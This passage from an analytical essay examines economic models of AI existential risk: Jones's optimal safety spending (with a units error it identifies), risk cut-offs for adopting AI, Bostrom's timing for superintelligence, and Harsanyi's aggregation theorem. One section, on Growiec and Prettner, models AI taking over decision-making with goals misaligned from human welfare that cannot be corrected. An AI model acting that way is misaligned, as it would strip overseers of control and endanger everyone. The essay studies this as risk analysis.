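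The 180 comes from official VSLs and national accounts. The other two numbers are guesses, and Jones has varied them. In his slides for a July 2025 meeting, he makes mitigation ten times as effective and the risk ten times smaller, which also gives 1.8 percent. He has also grown more cautious about the result. In his January 2025 draft, he called spending this much "likely optimal", but by March he wrote that it "could be optimal".

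### The risk function

To go beyond the quick estimate, Jones has to specify how risk responds to spending at every level. He assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx).

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. The parameter α controls how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Since α is hard to interpret by itself, Jones sets it using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on reducing it.

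| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation (δ₀) | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

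In the baseline, spending a year's GDP (about $31 trillion) would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5 percent.

Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year. He also reduces the value of life by a quarter, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the risk arrives. These two adjustments reduce the 180 years of consumption to roughly 120. He assumes that marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so someone who gives up a tenth of their consumption values the next dollar about 23 percent more. The baseline is cautious in that it leaves out any extra income or longer life that AI might bring.

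### Jones's results

The table gives the spending that Jones finds optimal when he changes one assumption at a time, and the risk that remains after it.

| Case | Spending, percent of GDP a year | Remaining risk, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Half the risk | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Twice the risk | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 |
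| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Four fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20 percent of removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Five years until the risk arrives | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

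Halving the risk has the same effect on spending as halving the value of life, because the calculation uses only their product. Spending is lower when mitigation is 20 or 80 percent effective than at the baseline of 50 percent. If mitigation works badly, there is less reason to pay for it, and if it works very well, a smaller sum removes most of the risk that money can remove.

In the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as today's population. He counts each of its members twice, since a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average living American. He describes this as tripling the value of life, but tripling it in his equation gives only 27 percent. To get 29.5 percent, you have to multiply by 3.67, which is the multiplier if you reduce the value of living people's lives by a quarter but leave the future generation's at full value. Either way, adding one generation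 nearly doubles the answer, and longtermists would consider one generation very few.

Jones also offers a shortcut that can be worked out by hand:

share of GDP ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT).

Here WTP is what the agent would pay to eliminate all the removable risk. That risk is half of 1 percent, and the agent's life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so WTP is 0.6 of a year's GDP. Subtracting 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, leaves 40 percent. The full solution is only 15.8 percent, and to see why it is so much lower we need the equation that Jones solves by computer. If s is the share of GDP spent, the baseline equation is

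e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)².

The left side grows as the easily removed risk runs out. The right side shrinks as the agent gets poorer and values the remaining consumption more. The shortcut replaces the exponential with a straight line, 1 + 6.93s, which is fine when s is small. At 40 percent of GDP, however, the exponential is 16 and the straight line is below 4, so the shortcut badly understates how hard it is to remove more risk. It also treats the value of a dollar as fixed. Restoring the exponential lowers the answer to 21 percent, and letting the value of a dollar rise as the agent gets poorer lowers it further, to 15.8. Jones also rounds 6.93 to 5 in the shortcut, which on its own would lower the answer a little. The shortcut works well enough with half the risk, giving 10 percent where the full solution gives 8.3.

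Since nobody knows the parameters, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each value at random from the ranges above, with every value in a range equally likely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. Adding one future generation raised the average to 18.4 percent of GDP and reduced the share of runs where optimal spending was zero to 15 percent. Letting the risk range up to 10 percent instead raised the average to 20.7 percent and reduced the share with zero spending to 12.8 percent.

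The zeros arise when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If mitigation were a fifth as effective, or a fifth as much of the risk were removable, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

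### The units do not match

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which eliminates two thirds of the removable risk. Jones values eliminating all of the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, so this reduction is worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP. The agent is therefore paying nearly four times what the reduction is worth.

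The trouble comes from a footnote. When Jones sets the effectiveness of spending, he counts one year's GDP as a tenth of the agent's income, so an income of 1 means ten years' worth. When he sets the value of life, he counts one year's consumption as 1 and gets 180, which is only 18 when measured in ten-year incomes. The equation combines the 180 with the ten-year income, so it overstates the value of mitigation relative to its cost by a factor of ten. Reading the income as annual does not help, because the agent then has to give up consumption in each of ten years and the equation includes the cost of only one.

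The condition for spending nothing has the same flaw. Spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk, and eliminating all of it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The benefit is therefore worth 0.3 of a year's GDP, however many years the spending takes, so the condition should not include the number of years, T. The first dollars return somewhat more than the average, but still only 42 cents each.

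With the units matched, the 4.23 in the baseline equation becomes 0.42, and the best amount to spend is zero. Zero is also best in every other row of the results table except the last, where counting a future generation justifies spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. Zero would be best in more than four fifths of the simulation runs. The quick estimate of 1.8 percent falls to 0.18 percent a year if the spending has to continue for ten years.

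The correction divides the benefit by ten, so raising the risk from the 1 percent Jones used, to be conservative, to 10 percent cancels it exactly. If the risk without mitigation is 10 percent, the corrected model gives Jones's original 15.8 percent of GDP. If it is 5 percent, the model gives 8.3 percent. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who accepts those estimates can therefore keep his large figures, but they do not follow from a risk of 1 percent.

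The survey's reliability is disputed. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari lists several biases that could distort such answers, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

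Jones's headline results have stayed the same since the March 2025 draft. His slides from August 2025 repeat the parameters and the simulation results. The paper is now a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). In its abstract, Jones now places the risk in "the next decade or two" instead of "the next decade", but keeps the Covid comparison, the $100,000 figure and the claim that at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios. When Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the article again gives an average of just over 8 percent.

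### What would the money achieve?

Even with the units matched, the answer depends on ξ, the effectiveness of spending, about which there is almost no evidence. Jones ends his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence exists. Chevalier notes that the technology for reducing AI risk is much less well defined than the technology for deflecting an asteroid, which engineers have shown they can do.

Lashkari points out that it is not even clear what the investment is. Most of the proposals he considers would also affect how AI is developed. If a government makes companies wait until a system passes a safety test, it delays any benefits from that system, and this loss doesn't appear in any research budget. In Jones's model, by contrast, the agent spends a single sum on safety and receives the same future income however much it spends.

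Lashkari also asks why the quick estimate and the full model are so far apart. The quick estimate, which assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, implies spending about $1,000 per person, while the full model's baseline implies nearly $14,000. Most of the gap comes from effectiveness. In the quick estimate, a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent. At the full model's optimum, it lowers the risk by 0.275 percent, more than 27 times as much. The two are consistent because Jones presents 0.01 as a plausible minimum, but the 0.275 figure follows entirely from the shape of the curve and the assumption that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk.

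That same assumption is pessimistic about sums that a government might actually spend, implying that $100 billion would eliminate only about 0.2 percent of the removable risk. Under the most optimistic value in the simulations, at which a year's GDP eliminates 99 percent, $100 billion would eliminate 1.5 percent. Jones's simulations therefore never include a case in which a few hundred billion dollars of research solves most of the problem. They also assume that the first dollar always achieves the most, which would be wrong if a research programme had to reach a certain size before it produced anything useful.

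Shulman and Thornley are far more hopeful than Jones about how much spending lowers risk. They assume that their $400 billion package would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, about 22 times the 0.0045 points by which the same sum would cut AI risk on Jones's baseline. Their package is mostly for pandemics, so the two figures are for different programmes. If spending on AI risk worked as well as they expect their package to, the best amount would be about 1.3 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $420 billion, instead of the zero implied by Jones's own value for effectiveness. This calculation matches the units and leaves the rest of Jones's baseline unchanged.

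Other models have not supplied the missing evidence. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the low probabilities they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Like Jones's $100,000, this figure is the price of complete safety, because they compare a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome.

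Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does model how safety work lowers the danger, by tracking how an AI company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and more capable systems. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, and doing more of that research early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. Customers lose about a ninth of the value they would have received from the service while the most advanced systems were being developed. That loss is tiny next to a year's GDP, so safety work is far cheaper in Gan's scenario than in Jones's model. But Gan bases the scenario on judgements about risk rather than estimating the probabilities from data.

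Jones's more modest recommendation can be checked without his model. He says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, on mitigation. Lashkari's figures for American spending on climate change, between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP, show that a government can find sums of this size. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, spending $100 billion is worth the cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. It would achieve a little over a third of the required reduction on Jones's baseline, and more than eight times the required reduction on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption.

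## How much extinction risk would the same values accept in return for growth?

In Jones's spending model, AI arrives whatever the agent does, and the agent chooses only how much to spend on safety. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses the same $10 million VSL to work out when a society should refuse the technology altogether. On Jones's middle assumptions, a planner who maximises everyone's expected welfare would refuse any one-off extinction risk above about 5 percent if AI brings only faster growth. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the limit rises to 29 percent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts years of life instead of dollars, gets limits as high as 97 percent.

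### A risk for every year of growth

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent for every year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk and c for consumption per person. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors consume the same amount ever after. The planner chooses T to maximise

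e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is the utility of a year's consumption and being dead counts as zero. Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice.

Another year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar is worth the marginal utility of money, u′(c). The planner should therefore continue as long as δ × u(c) is smaller than g × c × u′(c), or in other words as long as

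u(c)/(u′(c) × c) < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. We can calculate its current value from the VSL. For someone with 40 years to live, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average American consumption. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, which is 10. Since 6 is less than 10, the planner starts using AI, and stops once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

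How soon that happens depends on how fast the marginal utility of money falls, which economists describe with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to a half if γ is 1 (known as log utility), to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. If c is consumption and today's level is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c with log utility and 7c − 1 when γ is 2. With log utility, that value reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption has grown 55-fold. When γ is 2, it reaches 10 when c is 11/7, an increase of 57 percent.

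| Curvature of utility | Consumption multiplied by | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33 percent |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4 percent |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2 percent |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts using AI, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both risk values, and switching from one to the other can change the answer from 40 years of AI to none.

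The switch is less abrupt than it looks, because the ratio of 6 between the value of a year of life and consumption is uncertain. In his later spending paper, Jones puts average consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 times consumption. With log utility and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the planner would then use AI for about five years and accept a total risk of 10 percent.

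Jones points out that poorer people would take more risk than richer ones. When γ is 2, everybody wants to stop taking the risk at the same level of consumption, 57 percent above today's American average. Someone who now consumes half the average would want to continue for about 11 years, at a total extinction risk of 11 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to start.

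### What a ceiling on utility does

When γ is 2, the utility of a year in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c. That is 6 at today's consumption, and it stays below 7 however much consumption grows. Log utility rises slowly but has no upper limit.

Jones's second model shows how much the ceiling matters. In this model, adopting AI carries a one-time extinction risk, δ, and survivors get either 10 percent growth or, in the extreme case, infinite consumption immediately. With γ of 2, infinite consumption reaches the utility ceiling of 7, while today's consumption gives 6. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, a planner would accept the extreme case when (1 − δ) × 7 is greater than 6, which means a risk below one in seven, or 14 percent. But on Jones's figures, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver half of the possible gain without AI, which lowers the cut-off to one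 in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

The table gives his cut-offs for a one-off risk, with and without a fall in ordinary deaths.

| Curvature of utility | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0 percent | 93.4 percent | 57.2 percent | 95.1 percent |
| γ = 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29.0 percent | 30.4 percent |
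| γ = 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent | 26.9 percent |

With exactly log utility, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a γ above 1, as does much of the economic literature. Disliking the conclusion is a reasonable ground for doubting log utility, but we can't infer the value of γ from it.

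The US health department, by contrast, assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income. This is closest to log utility, the case in which the planner takes a one-in-three chance of extinction. In Jones's model, when consumption rises by 1 percent, the VSL rises by about 1.2 percent under log utility, 2.2 percent with γ of 2, and 3.2 percent with γ of 3. But the department's assumption is meant for incomes close to today's. Even a perfect estimate of how people trade money for safety now could not show whether utility has a ceiling that matters at 55 times today's consumption, since almost nobody has lived at that level.

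### Trading lives for lives

An AI that could speed up growth so much might also cure diseases. Jones assumes that without AI 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and considers an AI that halves that rate, raising life expectancy to 200. With γ of 2 and 10 percent growth, the cut-off rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Almost all of the jump comes from the longer lives. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and the chance of dying reduces the expected value of later years by another 1 percent a year. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of good years worth a third more. A planner who cared about nothing else would accept a risk of up to 25 percent, because three quarters of four thirds is one. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, Jones's equation would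 give a cut-off of 26 percent. The extra growth, however fast, adds only three or four percentage points.

A ceiling on the utility of a year limits what money can add to that year, but not the value of having more years. As Jones puts it, ordinary deaths and extinction risk are in the same units.

Jones's planner also counts people who will be born later, but this does not affect the cut-offs in the table. They would be the same if nobody were ever born again and each living person discounted the future at 1 percent a year. Future people make a difference when Jones lowers the discount rate. With infinite consumption, γ of 2 and no change in mortality, the lower rate reduces the cut-off from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because a catastrophe would destroy more value. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 percent.

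Much of the benefit in that last result consists of additional people, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed and fewer deaths therefore make the population grow faster forever. He also gives a simpler example without permanent growth, in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve that. A planner who thinks extra people make the world no better would have to justify the risk with the longer lives alone.

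### A planner who can pay to remove the risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner would tolerate and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. The planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year for complete safety. Their planner has more to gain from AI than Jones's, because they expect an AI that can do every economically valuable task to let the economy grow as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. They also argue that growth on this scale requires people to hand over the important decisions to AI, because human decision-making would slow it down, and handing over those decisions creates the danger.

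Growiec and Prettner split the danger into four probabilities: that such an AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that, if they do not, they go wrong later and cannot be corrected (p₄). The probability of catastrophe is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent. A third of that comes from cases where the AI started with good goals.

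Jones's one-off risk leaves out this delayed danger. In his model with γ of 2, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of 7.1 percent in return for infinite consumption, but no more than about 0.15 percent a year if the risk continued forever.

Growiec and Prettner likewise find that the planner may prefer not to develop the technology if the risk cannot be eliminated. This changes only if utility has no upper bound, because the added wealth can then outweigh human extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

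### Counting years of life instead of dollars

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves consumption aside and asks how long people now alive could expect to live. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine.

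His simplest calculation takes one line. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, deaths would be so rare that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it now with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

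The disagreement with Jones is mainly about these lifespans. If we put Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years into Jones's model, with γ of 2, 10 percent growth and a discount rate of 1 percent, the cut-off is 72 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when AI had no effect on mortality.

Launching immediately may still be a mistake, because safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom therefore calculates how long to wait. His main table gives the best delay in years for different starting risks, where 0 means launching at once.

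| Yearly fall in the risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.9 | 58.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 31.4 | 35.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

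(The paper prints 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that the correct figure is 31.4, and Bostrom's formula confirms it.)

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 45 percent, which adds 70 years to life expectancy. Each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing the launch, which subtracts only about 18 years, so waiting is clearly better. As the risk shrinks, each further year removes less of it, and after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent, waiting longer no longer raises life expectancy. This threshold depends on how fast the risk falls, not on where it began. If safety research removes half the risk each year, people should wait until it is below 4 percent, but if it removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, they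 should launch at 69 percent.

Bostrom then supposes that people discount later years of life at 3 percent annually, which in his formula lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk for launching now rather than never from 97 to 44 percent. The limit rises again if life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer. He also assumes that each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, in line with health research. With all three changes, a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about 13 months instead of eight.

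In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. He concludes that developers should reach that stage quickly and then pause before deployment. When the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause ranges from zero to about 16 months. If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

A ceiling on the value of a long life would weaken this argument, just as a ceiling on utility weakens the argument from growth. Bostrom considers the idea that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. He accepts that this would make much longer delays worthwhile, but he rejects the idea because people may be reluctant to live on only when they expect to be ill and lonely. In one study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month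 of their next year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value the years they have left, but it is much weaker evidence that they would risk those years for another thousand.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might live in the future, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make their interests a central concern. Several commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the same complaint. One noted that, by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality.

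Bostrom replied that he does not endorse an ethics that counts only present people. He regards that view as one part of a more plausible one, and thinks its implications are worth working out separately. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That describes governments fairly, but it does not answer the objection, because even a modest concern for the future changes his results a great deal. The commenter who found the misprint assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6 percent. The people who waited could still expect to live 1,008 years.

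Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom relies on a calculation of welfare instead of what people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would take the gamble. Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

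Bostrom answered a similar comment by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want an analysis of the options. The comparison fails when one launch exposes everybody, including those who would have refused. Bostrom stresses that people's interests differ. Under his formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left does best if the launch happens when the risk is 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left does best if it is delayed until the risk is 13 percent. He also notes that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and sick, makes the best launch date earlier.

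Other commenters questioned Bostrom's assumption that a successful launch gives everyone a longer life. They objected that the benefits might go to a small elite, or that the survivors might live in servitude that is worse than death. If only one person in ten received the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy would still rise for any risk below 77 percent, even though nine tenths of humanity would be risking their lives for other people's benefit.

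One commenter asked whether we would kill 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent very long lives. In the simple model, this is equivalent to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. In the paper, he warns that its results are not a policy recommendation. Häggström thinks this warning lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that readers will draw anyway.

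### Refusing AI and making it safer are different choices

A country can consistently value present lives highly enough to spend billions on AI safety and still accept a large risk to all of them, because the two decisions involve different comparisons. We compare a dangerous AI with a safer one when deciding how much to spend on safety, but with no AI when deciding whether to accept the risk.

In Jones's one-off model, with γ of 2 and no change in mortality, the planner adopts the AI at an extinction risk of 3 percent, because the cut-off is 4.9 percent. Lowering that risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is still worth $1,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million, or $340 billion for 340 million Americans.

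The effect is even stronger on Bostrom's figures. At a risk of 20 percent, launching superintelligence gives each person an expected 1,120 years of life, compared with 40 if it is never launched. Cutting the risk to 19 percent adds another 14 years, more than a third of what the average person has left today. When people stand to gain more from a successful launch, they should accept more risk if the alternative is never launching, but they should also be willing to do more to reduce that risk.

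People could therefore have good reason to spend heavily on safety even if the cut-off is too high to justify stopping AI. How much to spend and whether to stop also depend on what would happen without superintelligence. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without it, though he does consider what would follow if it did. He calculates that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay does at today's death rates. People alive today could then want to launch superintelligence decades later, for the same selfish reasons that now favour an early launch.

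## When does adding up money agree with adding up welfare?

Shulman and Thornley add up dollars, while the planners in Jones's models maximise expected welfare. A measure that leaves everyone better off passes under both methods, and the methods always agree if an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's welfare. Otherwise they can conflict, because adding up dollars weights each person's welfare in inverse proportion to how much welfare that person gets from an extra dollar. Whether this weighting is defensible depends on why a planner should add up welfare at all. The best-known reason is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955.

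### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians had long held that the best policy is the one with the greatest total welfare. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves points out that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person but never explained why. Harsanyi found an explanation by considering risk. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe this as contrary to the prevailing approach, since economists of his time mostly ranked social outcomes as if everyone knew what each policy would bring.

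The theorem uses expected utility. We give Ann's best possible life a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a quiet life and a 50–50 gamble between her best and worst lives, the quiet life has a utility of 0.5. We find a gamble's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. Ann always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility if her preferences meet a few consistency requirements. One of these requirements is that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when we mix the same chance of a third gamble into both.

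Harsanyi needs three premises:

- Each person's preferences among risky options satisfy expected utility theory.
- The ranking of a planner, who compares the options for society as a whole, satisfies it too.
- If every person is indifferent between two options, so is the planner.

The last premise is a version of the Pareto principle. It applies ex ante, which means that people judge the options by their prospects before the risk resolves. From these premises it follows that the planner must rank options by a weighted sum,

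a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where each U is one person's expected utility and each a is a fixed weight. If the planner also prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider the theorem a candidate for the most important contribution to ethics in the last century, and they show that a case with two people is enough to understand it. Write W(a, b) for the planner's utility when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, and let W(0, 0) be 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann has a half chance of a in both tosses, and Bob has a half chance of b, so both are indifferent. The planner must be indifferent too, which means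 that

½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b).

The planner's utility is therefore the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob. To find Ann's part, suppose that Bob gets 0 whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between having a for certain and having her best life with probability a and her worst otherwise. So the planner is indifferent as well, and W(a, 0) equals a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, which gives

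W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

Each person's weight, Ann's or Bob's, is the value the planner puts on giving the best life to that person alone. If you think it matters whether people share the same fate, you could also object to the coin tosses, because Ann and Bob win or lose together in one toss and exactly one of them wins in the other.

Harsanyi's theorem applies to comparisons between options with the same population. An analysis that counts only people alive today meets this condition, because it includes the same people whether or not AI kills them and treats death as one possible outcome for them. Shulman and Thornley's $517 billion figure meets it because they exclude people not yet born. Once future people count, extinction changes who is in the population, and the theorem cannot be used to determine whether their never existing is a loss.

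### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi proved that weights exist, but his proof doesn't determine their values. Ann's scale from 0 to 1 is arbitrary. If we stretch it to run from 0 to 10 and divide her weight by 10, the planner's ranking stays the same. Giving Ann and Bob a weight of 1 each therefore treats them equally only if their scales already match, and we cannot tell from their choices among gambles whether Ann's best life is as good for her as Bob's is for him. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

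Adding the premise that swapping two people's positions makes no difference gives equal weights. In a separate argument, Harsanyi has an impartial observer imagine having an equal chance of being any member of society. But to swap Ann's position with Bob's, or to imagine being either of them, we must already be able to compare how well off they are.

If the only possible outcomes were that everyone lives or everyone dies, and everyone preferred to live, all positive weights would give the same ranking. Preferences determine the weights only when people's fortunes can vary separately. Here people's fortunes can vary separately because somebody has to pay for mitigation and some people would gain more from AI than others.

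The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark later developed. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose among gambles, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well people's lives go. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his complaint that Harsanyi's result "does not yield utilitarianism as such".

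Suppose Ann's quiet life gives her only 30 percent of the welfare of her best life, but has a utility of 0.5 because she dislikes gambling with her welfare. Suppose the same is true of Bob, and that the worst life contains no welfare. One policy gives both of them a quiet life, and another gives Ann the best life and Bob the worst. Total utility is 1 under either policy, but total welfare, counting the best life as 1, is 0.6 under the first and 1 under the second. A planner who followed Harsanyi with equal weights would be indifferent, while one who added up welfare would choose the second policy.

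Harsanyi replied that a planner who accepts his premises does maximise a sum of these utilities, and that refusing to call them welfare would be a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point but was right not to be moved by it. She argues that words like "well-being" had no exact scale before economists worked out expected utility. Similarly, everyone can agree that one cubic package is bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, the area of a face or the volume until someone chooses a measure. Greaves thinks Harsanyi chose a scale for well-being in the same way. She considers other ways to set the scale, such as counting the distinct levels of happiness between two states, but finds that they rest on doubtful assumptions.

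Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply does not depend on what the words mean. They start with a planner who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, measured without reference to gambles. They then suppose the planner can extend this ranking to gambles while keeping to Harsanyi's premises. If people's circumstances vary enough, the welfare numbers must match the utilities, apart from the choice of scale.

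In the example of Ann and Bob, it makes no difference on the welfare numbers who gets the best life and who gets the worst, so Harsanyi's premises commit the planner to giving them equal weight. Two quiet lives are then exactly as good as one best life and one worst, but on the welfare numbers they are worse. The planner therefore has to change the numbers or give up a premise.

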